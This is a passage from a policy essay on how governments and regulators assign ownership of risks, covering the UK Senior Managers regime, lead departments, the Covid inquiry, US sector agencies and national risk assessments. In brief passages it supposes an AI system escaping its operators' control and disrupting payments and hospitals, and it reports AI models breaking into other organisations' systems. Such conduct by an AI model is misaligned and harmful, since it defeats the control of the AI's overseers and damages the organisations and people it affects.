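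Her statement makes her responsible for "storing customers' crypto assets, including any keys that contractors hold". Eighteen months later a contractor wipes the wrong device, and £4 million of customers' assets are permanently lost. If the statement had not mentioned contractors, she could have argued that the chief of operations or whoever oversees outsourcing was responsible for the loss, and they could have argued that she was. Because it does mention them, the regulator knows to question her first.

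The map worked because the bank knew it was starting a new activity. If two private bankers had quietly begun keeping keys for favoured customers in an office safe, no committee would have met and no compliance officer would have looked for a gap. The activity would have had no owner, even though the rule required one.

A map of responsibilities also covers only one firm. Even with a perfect map at every bank in 2007, nobody would have been responsible for the risk that the banks would all get into trouble together.

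### Who has to prove that the steps were reasonable?

A senior manager has to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take, but she is not liable for everything that goes wrong in her area. In judging whether she took those steps, the PRA may consider the size and complexity of the firm, and whether she arranged and monitored any delegation properly.

The commission wanted the burden of proof to fall on senior managers. Once a regulator had succeeded in a case against a bank, the managers concerned would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failing, or face possible action themselves. Parliament enacted a version of this in 2013. The argument for it was much the same as for the reversed burden in safety law, that managers know best what they did and why.

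The law firm CMS's response, *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), objected that banks usually take key decisions collectively and that reversing the burden of proof meant "changing the rules to win the game". The first objection is weak, because the commission was complaining about exactly those collective decisions. The objection about fairness is stronger, because a ban can end a career and a manager may have no record of a sensible precaution taken six years ago.

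The reversed burden of proof never took effect. The government was preparing to extend the regime to the rest of the industry, including some very small firms, and argued that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. In 2016 Parliament replaced it with a "duty of responsibility", which requires the regulator to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Separate conduct rules require her to take reasonable steps to control her part of the business effectively.

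This made it harder to hold anyone responsible for unclaimed risks. If nobody at a bank looked for a hazard and the bank has no records of it, the regulator now has less evidence to use, whereas under the 1974 safety law the missing records would count against the employer.

### What the regulator's evaluation found

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2019 and 2020. It reviewed its own data, surveyed its supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and sent a survey to 140 firms, about 120 of which replied. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

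The main problem with the survey is that firms were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules, and the PRA advises caution for this reason. Sample size is a smaller problem. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned, but if the 120 firms were typical, chance alone would move a figure of 95% by only about four points either way.

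More independent evidence comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank employees whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the mix of employees surveyed was changing, and the first figure dates from the year the regime began, so we can't tell whether the share was already rising.

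The PRA's data on what firms did are less favourable to the regime. Between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut the variable pay of someone responsible. But the pay rules were older than the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything to them. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received only 16 such reports about senior managers, although firms had filled about 7,850 of the senior posts that it oversees.

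None of these figures shows whether banks took fewer bad risks. An econometric study would need similar banks outside the regime for comparison, but in Britain all similar banks came under it at the same time. The PRA could not compare Britain with other countries either, because those countries had too little experience of such schemes.

### Few fines, and the case of TSB

The regime has produced very few penalties. From March 2016 to September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine, according to figures obtained by the consultancy Bovill and reported in Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). The FCA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for his own conduct in trying to identify a whistleblower, not for neglecting a risk. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January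 2016, but the cases it had brought by then mostly involved standards older than the regime.

A failure at TSB tested whether a manager would answer for a risk in his area. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers then had trouble using their accounts. The supplier was an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. In 2022 the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The following year the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and that he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

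The commission would have seen this as progress. TSB's board had approved the move, and before 2016 everyone involved might have answered only that. This time the PRA could ask what one man had done about one supplier. But his fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's, and the regulators fined no other individual. It is hard to tell whether he was most at fault or his fault was just the easiest to prove.

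The PRA based that case on a conduct rule. Nobody had yet brought a case under the duty of responsibility when Mondaq reviewed the record in 2026, ten years after Parliament created the duty.

Supporters reply that the number of fines is a poor measure of how the regime works. The PRA regards it mainly as a tool for supervision. After meeting a bank, it increasingly writes to ask which senior manager will deal with each important risk. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask who was "on the hook" for each of its priorities. A named person may well act faster than a committee, even if no one expects a fine. Still, the evaluation also found that managers had become less nervous about the regime as they got used to it. That may be healthy, or it may be because they have noticed that fines are rare.

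### The Australian version

Australia introduced a similar scheme for banks in 2018 and later replaced it with the Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. A firm's accountable executives must together cover every part of its operations, and if two share a responsibility, both are accountable for it.

Unlike the British law, the Australian law does not let regulators fine an executive simply for breaching the accountability duties. They can disqualify her, and her employer must hold back part of her bonus for at least four years and cut it if she fails in those duties. Cutting the bonus may be more reliable than a British fine because the firm already has the money, but it depends on the firm being willing to punish one of its own executives.

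### Paperwork and recruitment

The regime's critics complain most about paperwork. A manager who may one day have to defend her decisions has a reason to record all of them, even if the records don't help anyone manage the risk. The FCA estimates that compliance costs firms a total of £434.5 million a year, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

However, much of that burden has little to do with naming owners. Under the certification part of the regime, firms must check every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Abolishing those checks alone would save £133 million a year. Some of the paperwork for senior managers is also useful. Several firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between them, and a successor may learn what to worry about from a note that a departing manager wrote to protect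 herself.

The second complaint is that good candidates will refuse jobs that carry personal liability. Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed. Some had difficulty attracting people from information technology and digital services, where demand was already high and the regime was unfamiliar. The PRA had no data on whether the regime deterred candidates from outside British finance. AI companies could have the same difficulty recruiting technical experts to take responsibility for risks.

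### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government said the regime had raised standards, but set out to halve its burden. The first changes, in April 2026, were small. Firms now have up to six months to tell the FCA about changes to their statements and maps, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). From July, holders of the catch-all SMF18 function at firms that only the FCA regulates could also take on any prescribed responsibility.

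Three months later, on 22 October 2026, the FCA proposed to abolish SMF18 as part of a much larger package from the two regulators. The package would also end certification, drop nine prescribed responsibilities, and let firms update their statements and maps without sending in the revised versions. For some posts, including head of internal audit and chair of the risk committee, firms would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment.

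These are still proposals. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), the consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by 30 June and bring them in about six months later. Many of the changes also need a new Act. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the Bill had passed the Lords and was in the Commons in late November.

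National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the regulators think firms have overused SMF18 and so created too many senior managers. It says the regulators would remove the function only at firms that the FCA alone regulates, but A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) describes the change as affecting banks as well. The confusion may come from the term "FCA-only function", which Katten uses for SMF18. The FCA can be the only regulator in charge of a function even at a bank that both regulators supervise.

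If SMF18 is removed, firms will have to give its responsibilities to their other senior managers. At the bank with the crypto assets, the service would probably pass to the chief of operations. He has a bigger budget and more authority than the unit's manager, and he sits closer to the board. But he would have the keys in addition to his other duties, and he still wouldn't understand them. The FCA's answer is to let managers rely more on delegation and layers of management to show that they are in control. This is reasonable as long as the responsibility stays at the top, although bankers before 2008 could also point to many layers of management.

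The other changes mainly weaken outside checking. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that notification could let unsuitable people into senior posts. Firms would still have to vet them, and the regulators could still insist on approval in exceptional cases. The change to the maps has attracted less attention, but it matters more for unclaimed risks. A supervisor who receives a revised map can spot a responsibility with no owner before anything goes wrong, but if the map stays inside the firm, she has to think to ask for it.

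## What happens when one agency is named the lead?

A ministry's mandate, like a bank's map of responsibilities, covers only that institution. When a risk crosses several ministries, governments usually name a lead agency, a public body that coordinates or answers for the government's work on that risk. Britain had a list of lead agencies by 2002 and relied on that system when Covid-19 arrived. A public inquiry has since examined how well it worked.

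### How Britain chooses a lead department

Councils and emergency services deal with most British emergencies. If one is too large or complex for them, a lead government department takes charge. A minister told the Lords that it was essential to be clear in advance which department this would be (Hansard, 2002).

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, chooses the leads. It usually picks the department that already makes policy on the subject. The Treasury writes financial policy, for example, so it also leads if financial services break down. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists leads for 46 types of emergency, including drought, dam failures and volcanic ash. Defra now leads on surface water flooding, which nobody was responsible for in Hull in 2007.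 This makes Defra responsible within central government, but it doesn't settle who owns the drains.

Before an emergency, the lead must look out for new risks in its field, assess how likely and harmful they are, try to prevent them, and write and rehearse plans. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK Government's manual for crises in central government, sets out the lead's duties during an emergency. The lead collects information, sets objectives, coordinates the other departments, obtains scientific advice and keeps the public informed. It also briefs ministers and answers to Parliament.

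After an emergency, the lead department gathers the lessons and leads on evidence to any public inquiry, but another department may take over the recovery. For floods, for instance, Defra leads the response and the housing ministry leads the recovery. For riots in England, the list of lead departments doesn't specify who leads the recovery, because that depends on the scale and nature of the incident.

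When it isn't clear who should lead, perhaps because a fuel shortage has turned into public disorder, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on which department to choose and runs the response itself until a lead is confirmed. It also looks for a substitute if the usual lead is a regulator that cannot do the whole job without compromising its independence. According to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, is the official in charge of a crisis when nobody else clearly is.

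This is a default owner, like the client on a building site, but it takes effect only once an emergency has begun. Before then, each department looks for new risks within its assigned areas. A hazard outside those areas has a lead only if the Cabinet Office notices it and designates one.

Frontier AI is not among the 46 types, although the government left a few risks off the published list for national security reasons. Much of the list assigns a lead department according to what has stopped working, whatever the cause. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and disrupted card payments, telephone networks and hospitals, the Treasury would lead on the payments, the science and technology department on the telephones and the health department on the hospitals. Each would know its own sector, but the list makes none of them responsible for finding out how to stop the system.

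### A pandemic under the health department

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. The Department of Health and Social Care was named as responsible for that risk. Yet Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1*, that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

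Public Health England, one of the department's agencies, had separate teams for subjects including mathematical modelling, behavioural science, mapping, training and diseases carried by insects. There were also two boards for pandemic flu. But Hallett found that the department had never made sure these groups added up to a permanent capacity to deal with a health emergency at scale. It gained that capacity only in October 2021, when the UK Health Security Agency began work.

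Hallett's main objection was that no single department, however well run, could have prepared for a pandemic. A pandemic can cause a social and economic crisis, so preparing for one involves the whole government. The health department already had its everyday work to do, and it had no authority over other departments, so it could not settle disagreements. If it had wanted health facilities built at the border, it would have had to direct the Home Office to build them, and the foreign and trade ministries might reasonably have disagreed. If it had wanted a plan to support people's incomes, the Treasury might have worried about the cost. The health department was also poorly placed to coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

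In practice, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took over once the pandemic began. Hallett concluded that the lead department model was "fundamentally unsuited" to preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system of government. She recommended abolishing it for those emergencies and making the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments, help them correct problems, and take unresolved problems to a committee of ministers.

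An internal government review in 2022, cited by Hallett, found that the approach could stall when a new kind of crisis did not fit neatly within one department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. The departments may have wanted to avoid blame, or they may have doubted that they could do the job. Either way, relying on departments to recognise a risk as theirs works worst for the risks that most need an owner.

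Hallett's argument about authority is convincing, but the evidence that the Cabinet Office would have prepared better is weaker. The Cabinet Office already contained the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which was responsible for preparing for major emergencies and produced the national risk assessments that Hallett also criticised. The government had also abolished the ministerial subcommittee that oversaw such threats. Making the Cabinet Office responsible for the risk would have put a more powerful body in charge, but somebody would still have had to check that it was using that power.

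### Why ministers kept the model

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more about these emergencies but refused to abolish the lead departments. It argued that they provide a clear line of accountability, and that whoever best understands a risk and has the relationships and means to deal with it should be responsible for it. In an update that July, the UK Government (2025) added that duplicating the departments' work at the centre would create confusion about who was planning what and who was talking to whom.

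The update gave the example of a national power cut. The energy department would work with the company that runs the electricity system to restore power, while the health and education departments dealt with hospitals and schools. The Cabinet Office would coordinate them. It would make little sense for the Cabinet Office to employ a second set of energy experts who might give the company different instructions.

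Hallett and the government disagreed partly because she mainly wanted the owner of a risk to have authority over the other departments, while ministers wanted it to have expertise. To provide both, the government now has the Cabinet Office "co-lead" each of the most serious risks with the relevant department, and they jointly chair the boards that review plans for some of them.

Joint leadership can again leave a risk with no one responsible for it unless it is clear which leader answers for what. The government promised to set this out in a document called *Lead Government Department Expectations* by the end of 2025. In June 2026, a minister promised updated guidance for departments "this year", according to Hansard's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). That guidance may be the same document.

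The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, dealt with decisions made during the pandemic. In its response of March 2026, the UK Government (2026) said that the Cabinet Office had worked with other departments on an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. In a long crisis, a taskforce in the Cabinet Office would take over from the emergency committee, COBR, and the cabinet secretary would appoint a senior official to be responsible for it. By default, one committee of ministers would set strategy and another would oversee operations. The government tested parts of this in the autumn of 2025 in Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far, and plans to report the findings in winter 2026. It is also reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergencies, and must report by March 2027.

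These changes mostly concern what happens once an emergency has begun. Hallett's recommendation was about preparation, which the health department still leads. The department published a new pandemic strategy on the same day as the government's response. In July 2026 the UK Government (2026) confirmed that each risk in the national assessment has a lead department. The same document describes AI as a longer-term challenge to the economy, jobs and social trust, but names no department to lead on AI.

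Outside checking is still weak. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2025) describes the plans for catastrophic risks as internal, so the public cannot judge them. Older guidance, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *The Lead Government Department and its role*, provided for monitoring and audit of departments' plans, but it was written partly for the departments' own internal auditors. Hallett wanted an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and called this the most important of her ten recommendations. Markson (2025) explains in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers accepted the need for independent advice without agreeing to set up the body. They did create a single committee of ministers on resilience, but a Cabinet Office minister chairs it, rather than the prime minister or deputy prime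 minister as Hallett had wanted.

### American sector agencies and AI

The United States divides much of this work by industry. It recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and assigns at least one sector risk management agency to each. Each agency assesses its sector's risks, shares information about threats and helps companies to prepare. The Department of Energy does this for energy, the Treasury for finance and the EPA for water. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) looks after several sectors itself and coordinates the rest.

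Naming an agency the lead for a sector does not by itself give it much power over that sector. In March 2023 EPA told states that they must check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems, arguing that its existing powers over drinking water covered cybersecurity. Three states sued, with support from the water industry. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October. EPA's status as sector lead gave it no other authority to impose the requirement.

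In October 2023 President Biden ordered the sector agencies to assess how using AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to failures and attacks. They had 90 days to complete the first assessments and were to repeat them every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first set in *Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2024 report.

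All the agencies had submitted their assessments and described how their sectors might use AI. But most had not fully identified the risks, and none had measured both how much harm a risk could do and how likely it was. Without both measures, they couldn't tell which risks mattered most, so none had fully matched precautions to risks. A reader of such an assessment might learn that a power company could use AI to balance its grid and that the software could fail, but not whether the company should worry more about that failure or about a forged email.

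The agencies complained that 90 days was too short. GAO thought DHS was also at fault because its instructions left out some necessary steps. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps, and DHS agreed. A month later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required agencies to fill in the template every year. That requirement is gone even if DHS has since finished the template. Congress could have made the duty more durable by putting it in a statute.

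Even perfect assessments would have missed part of the problem, because they went sector by sector. Banks, hospitals and power companies may all use the same general-purpose model. Each agency would look only at its own sector's use, so it could miss a fault that was tolerable in any one sector but serious if it appeared in all of them on the same day.

### Two owners for financial stability

Before 2008, Britain's financial regulators left that kind of gap between them, and so did America's. Both countries created a new body to fill it, but gave the two bodies very different powers.

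Britain set up the Financial Policy Committee within the Bank of England under the Financial Services Act 2012. The Bank's governor chairs it, and its members include the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and several outside experts. Few bodies have such a clear duty to look for risks that nobody else has claimed. By law, the committee must identify and monitor systemic risks, meaning risks to the financial system as a whole, and act to remove or reduce them.

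On certain subjects, the committee can direct the FCA and the PRA, and they must obey. For example, it can order them to limit how many mortgages lenders give to people borrowing a large share of a home's value. The Treasury chooses these subjects, with Parliament's approval. On anything else, the committee can make recommendations, including "comply or explain" recommendations, which the regulators must either follow or publicly give reasons for not following. It can also recommend that the Treasury extend regulation to activities that no regulator covers.

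A recommendation can be enough to make regulators act. In June 2014 the committee was worried about household debt but could not yet give directions about mortgages. It recommended that each lender limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of its new mortgages. The PRA and the FCA both put this into effect within months. It probably helped that the PRA was then part of the Bank and that the heads of both regulators sat on the committee. A distant or hostile regulator might only have explained why it was not complying.

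The committee has less influence over other parts of finance. In September 2022 a sudden fall in the price of British government bonds forced many pension funds to sell bonds to raise cash, which drove the price down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall. In 2018 the committee had examined the danger from pension funds' borrowing, but it could not direct the Pensions Regulator, whose job was to protect pension schemes, not the bond market. In March 2023 the committee recommended that the regulator have a remit to consider financial stability.

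The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the American equivalent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. Most of its ten voting members run agencies with their own statutes and relationships with Congress. The council can recommend stricter standards to these agencies, but it can't order them to make rules. An agency that receives a recommendation has 90 days to impose the standards or explain in writing why it won't.

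The council came close to using this power over money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts and which had suffered a run in 2008. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not agree on how to reform them. The council published draft recommendations that November but never finalized them, and in 2014 the SEC adopted its own reforms. The council's pressure may have helped bring about those reforms, but the SEC might have acted anyway.

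### MetLife goes to court

The council's strongest power is to place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules if the company's distress could threaten financial stability. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. The power was a direct response to the near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008. AIG's dealings had become dangerous to the whole financial system, and no regulator had taken charge of that danger.

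In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, one of the country's largest life insurers. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned the decision. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance without explaining why. The guidance had led companies to expect the council to consider how vulnerable they were to financial trouble. Instead, the council had assumed that MetLife was already in trouble and asked what would happen next. She also held that the council should have considered what designation would cost the company.

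The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new president. The council had also designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital, and by October 2018 it had released all three. It had filled a gap in regulation and then reopened it, although Congress had not changed the law.

Designation had some success while it lasted. GE Capital sold much of its lending business and won its release in 2016 by showing that it had become smaller and less risky. But the power depended on the council's willingness to use it, which changed with the government. It also depended on persuading a court, and the first part of Collyer's reasoning makes that especially hard for rare catastrophes. If a regulator has to assess how likely a company is to fail in a way that nobody has seen before, the company's lawyers can always call the estimate speculative. The council's defenders could reply that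 its job was to ask what would happen if MetLife failed, because nobody had predicted AIG's failure either.

British directions are less exposed to this sort of challenge because they go to regulators, which then make rules for a whole class of firms. The council had to single out individual companies, which gave each a strong reason to fight. The comparison is limited because neither country has had another crisis on the scale of 2008, and American bank regulators made banks hold much more capital over the same period without being told to by the council.

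### When a treaty requires a lead

A government that doesn't want to take responsibility for a risk can avoid naming a lead agency, unless a treaty requires one. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must designate or establish a national authority to deal with the other members and with the international organisation that carries out inspections. Nearly all of the 193 members have done so, probably in part because the inspectors need someone to send them declarations about chemical plants and meet them at the airport, and they notice if nobody does. Far fewer members have passed all the laws that the convention requires, and without those laws a national authority may have little power over chemical companies.

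The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report disease outbreaks, have long required each state to have a "focal point" that the World Health Organization can contact at any time. Amendments agreed in 2024 also require a national authority to coordinate how the state carries out the regulations. The focal point may be a small office in a health ministry that can pass on a warning but can't make anyone act on it. The new authority is supposed to help with that, though each country's law will determine whether it can overrule a finance or transport ministry. The amendments came into force in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July.

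The EU's AI Act covers more of the five tests than the chemical weapons treaty does, because it requires states to fund and staff the authorities they name. Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify such systems. The authorities must be impartial and have enough money and enough staff who understand AI.

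The EU's AI Act gave governments until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most of the 27 member states missed the deadline. The European Commission can take a late state to court, but that is slow, and the Act assigns the powers to no one in the meantime. If it had given them to a particular ministry until the government chose another body, a missed deadline would not have left a gap.

### When the lead also promotes the industry

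The agency that knows an industry best is often the one whose job is to make it grow. From 1982 the US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year as the government's share of the proceeds, and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history.

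A presidential commission reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had come before safety for years, under presidents of both parties. The agency had too little money and too few engineers who understood deepwater drilling. After Piper Alpha, it considered requiring operators to adopt a safety management system, but left it voluntary after the industry objected. Companies answered to nobody else for safe drilling, and they knew that the politicians who oversaw the agency wanted the oil.

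Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split up. By October 2011 one office collected the money, one bureau handled leases and another enforced safety. The government had also made safety management systems compulsory. Britain had made a similar separation when it moved offshore safety to HSE, because the Department of Energy was also responsible for getting the oil out.

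Separating the functions was sensible but did not by itself produce a good regulator. In February 2016 GAO reported that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced the rules. The bureau also answered to the same interior secretary as the bureau that sold the leases. The commission had wanted the safety regulator's director to serve a fixed term, so that a secretary could not easily remove the director over an expensive safety decision.

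Britain is now bringing the two functions closer together for AI. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reports that AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, are moving to the Cabinet Office. A new taskforce at the centre of government will pursue AI's opportunities for growth. The conflict is milder than the one in the Minerals Management Service, because the institute doesn't license or punish anyone. But its findings could reflect badly on its own department's AI strategy. The Cabinet Office also designates the lead for each risk, so while promoting AI it would have to decide whether a danger from AI needed an owner in another department.

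## Does a legal duty to assess national risks find the ones nobody claims?

A government can't appoint a lead agency for a danger that nobody has noticed, and busy officials have little reason to look for new dangers. A legal duty to assess national risks requires someone to look for them. The better laws also set a deadline and require a report to people who can ask questions about it, such as a legislative committee.

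Assessing a risk is different from doing something about it. Suppose a law required every council to inspect its bridges once a year and report the results to a committee. An engineer could find a crack, report it and answer the committee's questions, and everyone would have obeyed the law even if nobody had decided to mend the bridge. The report would still have some value, because if the bridge fell down, nobody on the council could claim ignorance, one of the usual excuses in Thompson's account of responsibility.

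### An American law on global catastrophes

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The law concerns events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, including those that could cause human extinction.

The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of these risks with senior officials from across the government, including the Treasury, the Pentagon and NASA. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. The reports go to four committees of Congress.

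The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall in the next ten. It must also contain a comprehensive list of potential threats, even very unlikely ones. This is the Act's most promising requirement for finding unclaimed risks. The Act names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. It doesn't name AI, but its examples include threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies".

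The Act also requires the secretary to add an annex to the government's existing emergency plans, explaining how to meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. The planners must assume that infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments barely function and that the armed forces can do little to help. FEMA must then test the annex in an exercise.

The Act goes beyond assessment, but its plan is for surviving a catastrophe rather than preventing one. According to the U.S. Code, the secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. If an assessment found that one company was endangering the whole world, the secretary could tell Congress but could not use this law to make the company stop.

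### What RAND reported

The government gave the work to a centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers the five hazards that Congress had named, plus AI. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), it came out about two weeks before 13 November 2024, which made it roughly ten months late. The Act sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

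For each hazard, the researchers described the most serious consequences, the quality of the evidence, whether the risk was likely to change within ten years, and what anyone could do about it. They estimated likelihood only where they thought it feasible, and one section of the report is titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". They estimated that a supervolcano has a supereruption about once every 15,000 years, or about a 0.2% chance over 30 years. For nuclear war, they reported estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. The Act called for the cumulative risk from all threats, but the report's summary doesn't give it. This was probably sensible, because the total would depend almost entirely on which estimate of nuclear war they used.

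Willis and colleagues thought AI could make existing catastrophic risks worse, including those from nuclear war and pandemics. They thought it could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or disempower humans. They called the likelihood deeply uncertain and found little data or rigorous modelling. Their options for reducing the risk included monitoring AI systems after release, keeping the ability to roll them back, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. But under response and recovery they wrote "not applicable", because they were too unsure how a disaster would unfold. They had suggestions under that heading for the other five hazards, including evacuating people and finding replacement resources after a supervolcano eruption, which nobody knows how to prevent.

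Later events have weakened that answer. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and how Anthropic's models breached other organisations' systems. None of these incidents was a global catastrophe, but they suggest that someone could usefully plan how to cut off such a system and warn its victims.

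RAND addressed its recommendations to "the United States and other countries", so no particular agency is accountable for any of them. It also advised governments to develop plans for a risk once the evidence is adequate. This is a problem for new hazards, which start with hardly any evidence and may never get more unless somebody takes responsibility for studying them. RAND did recommend that the federal government fund research and that plans allow for uncertainties nobody can resolve.

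Congress seems to have learned more from the assessment about risks it already knew of than about any it had overlooked, partly because DHS and FEMA had asked for a focus on these six. The report's summary ends by mentioning other risks that may be "lurking in the shadows of society's collective ignorance", and the comprehensive list was meant to find those.

### Deadlines that depend on an undated plan

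Congress set no deadline for the response annex. FEMA must hold the exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. DHS can therefore postpone both the exercise and the report by not finishing the annex. Neither DHS nor FEMA appears to have announced that the annex is complete or that the exercise has taken place. They might have reasons to keep such a plan confidential, but then the public cannot know whether it exists.

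The next assessment is due in December 2033. A ten-year gap is reasonable for supervolcanoes, since little about them will change, but it is far too long for AI, because the researchers could not say with any confidence how much that risk would change within the decade.

### Britain puts the duty on councils and fire services

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 places the legal duty on local bodies, such as councils, police forces, fire services and hospitals, rather than on central government. They must assess the risk of emergencies from time to time and keep plans for dealing with them, and they work together in local resilience forums. If a council neglects the duty, a minister can take it to the High Court.

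Local bodies are good at finding local hazards. A county fire service knows about the chemical works by the river, but it cannot estimate the chance that a new virus will emerge abroad or that an AI model will misbehave in a data centre in Texas. For those risks, it depends on an assessment made in London.

The Act places no general duty on ministers to make that national assessment, so they do it as a matter of policy. The full version is classified, but the government publishes a shorter one, the National Risk Register. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) describes the register as published every two years since 2008, but the edition after 2017 did not appear until December 2020, and the next came out in August 2023. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. In an accompanying booklet, *A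 Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government promises updates "at appropriate intervals", which sets no deadline.

A legal duty to assess national risks could matter even though ministers already assess them without one. Ministers now decide when to do it and what to cover. A future government could stop without asking Parliament, much as President Trump ended the American sector agencies' yearly AI assessments. The British government is reviewing the 2004 Act but does not seem eager to take on new duties. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the Act as broadly "fit for purpose" and mentions plans to give regional mayors a bigger role.

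### Planning for the wrong pandemic

In the risk assessment chapter of the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, Hallett's main criticism was that officials relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. They warned in the 2017 risk register that a flu pandemic could make half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people, while an outbreak of another new infectious disease might kill up to 100. Covid-19 belonged to the second category and killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

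Officials also assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they planned for many sick and dead people and gave much less thought to mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, which might have kept the numbers down. Hallett also found that officials had paid too little attention to how several risks might combine, to long-term risks and to their effect on vulnerable people, and that they had not connected the assessment properly to the plans.

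A legal duty to assess risks would probably not have prevented these mistakes, because Britain was already under one when it prepared for the wrong pandemic. A 2013 EU law on civil protection requires member states to assess their disaster risks, nationally or by region, and to send the European Commission a summary every three years. The first summaries were due in December 2015, and the law applied to Britain until the end of 2020. One country's experience doesn't prove much, but it is hard to see why a similarly worded British statute would have worked better.

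The EU duty is still useful because the Commission combines the summaries into an overview of the risks facing the whole EU, which gives it a chance to spot a danger that crosses borders or that most governments have left out. Since a 2019 amendment, states must also describe how they are preparing for the main cross-border risks and, where appropriate, for unlikely but severe ones. However, states can withhold information that affects their security, and the Commission cannot order them to act on what they find.

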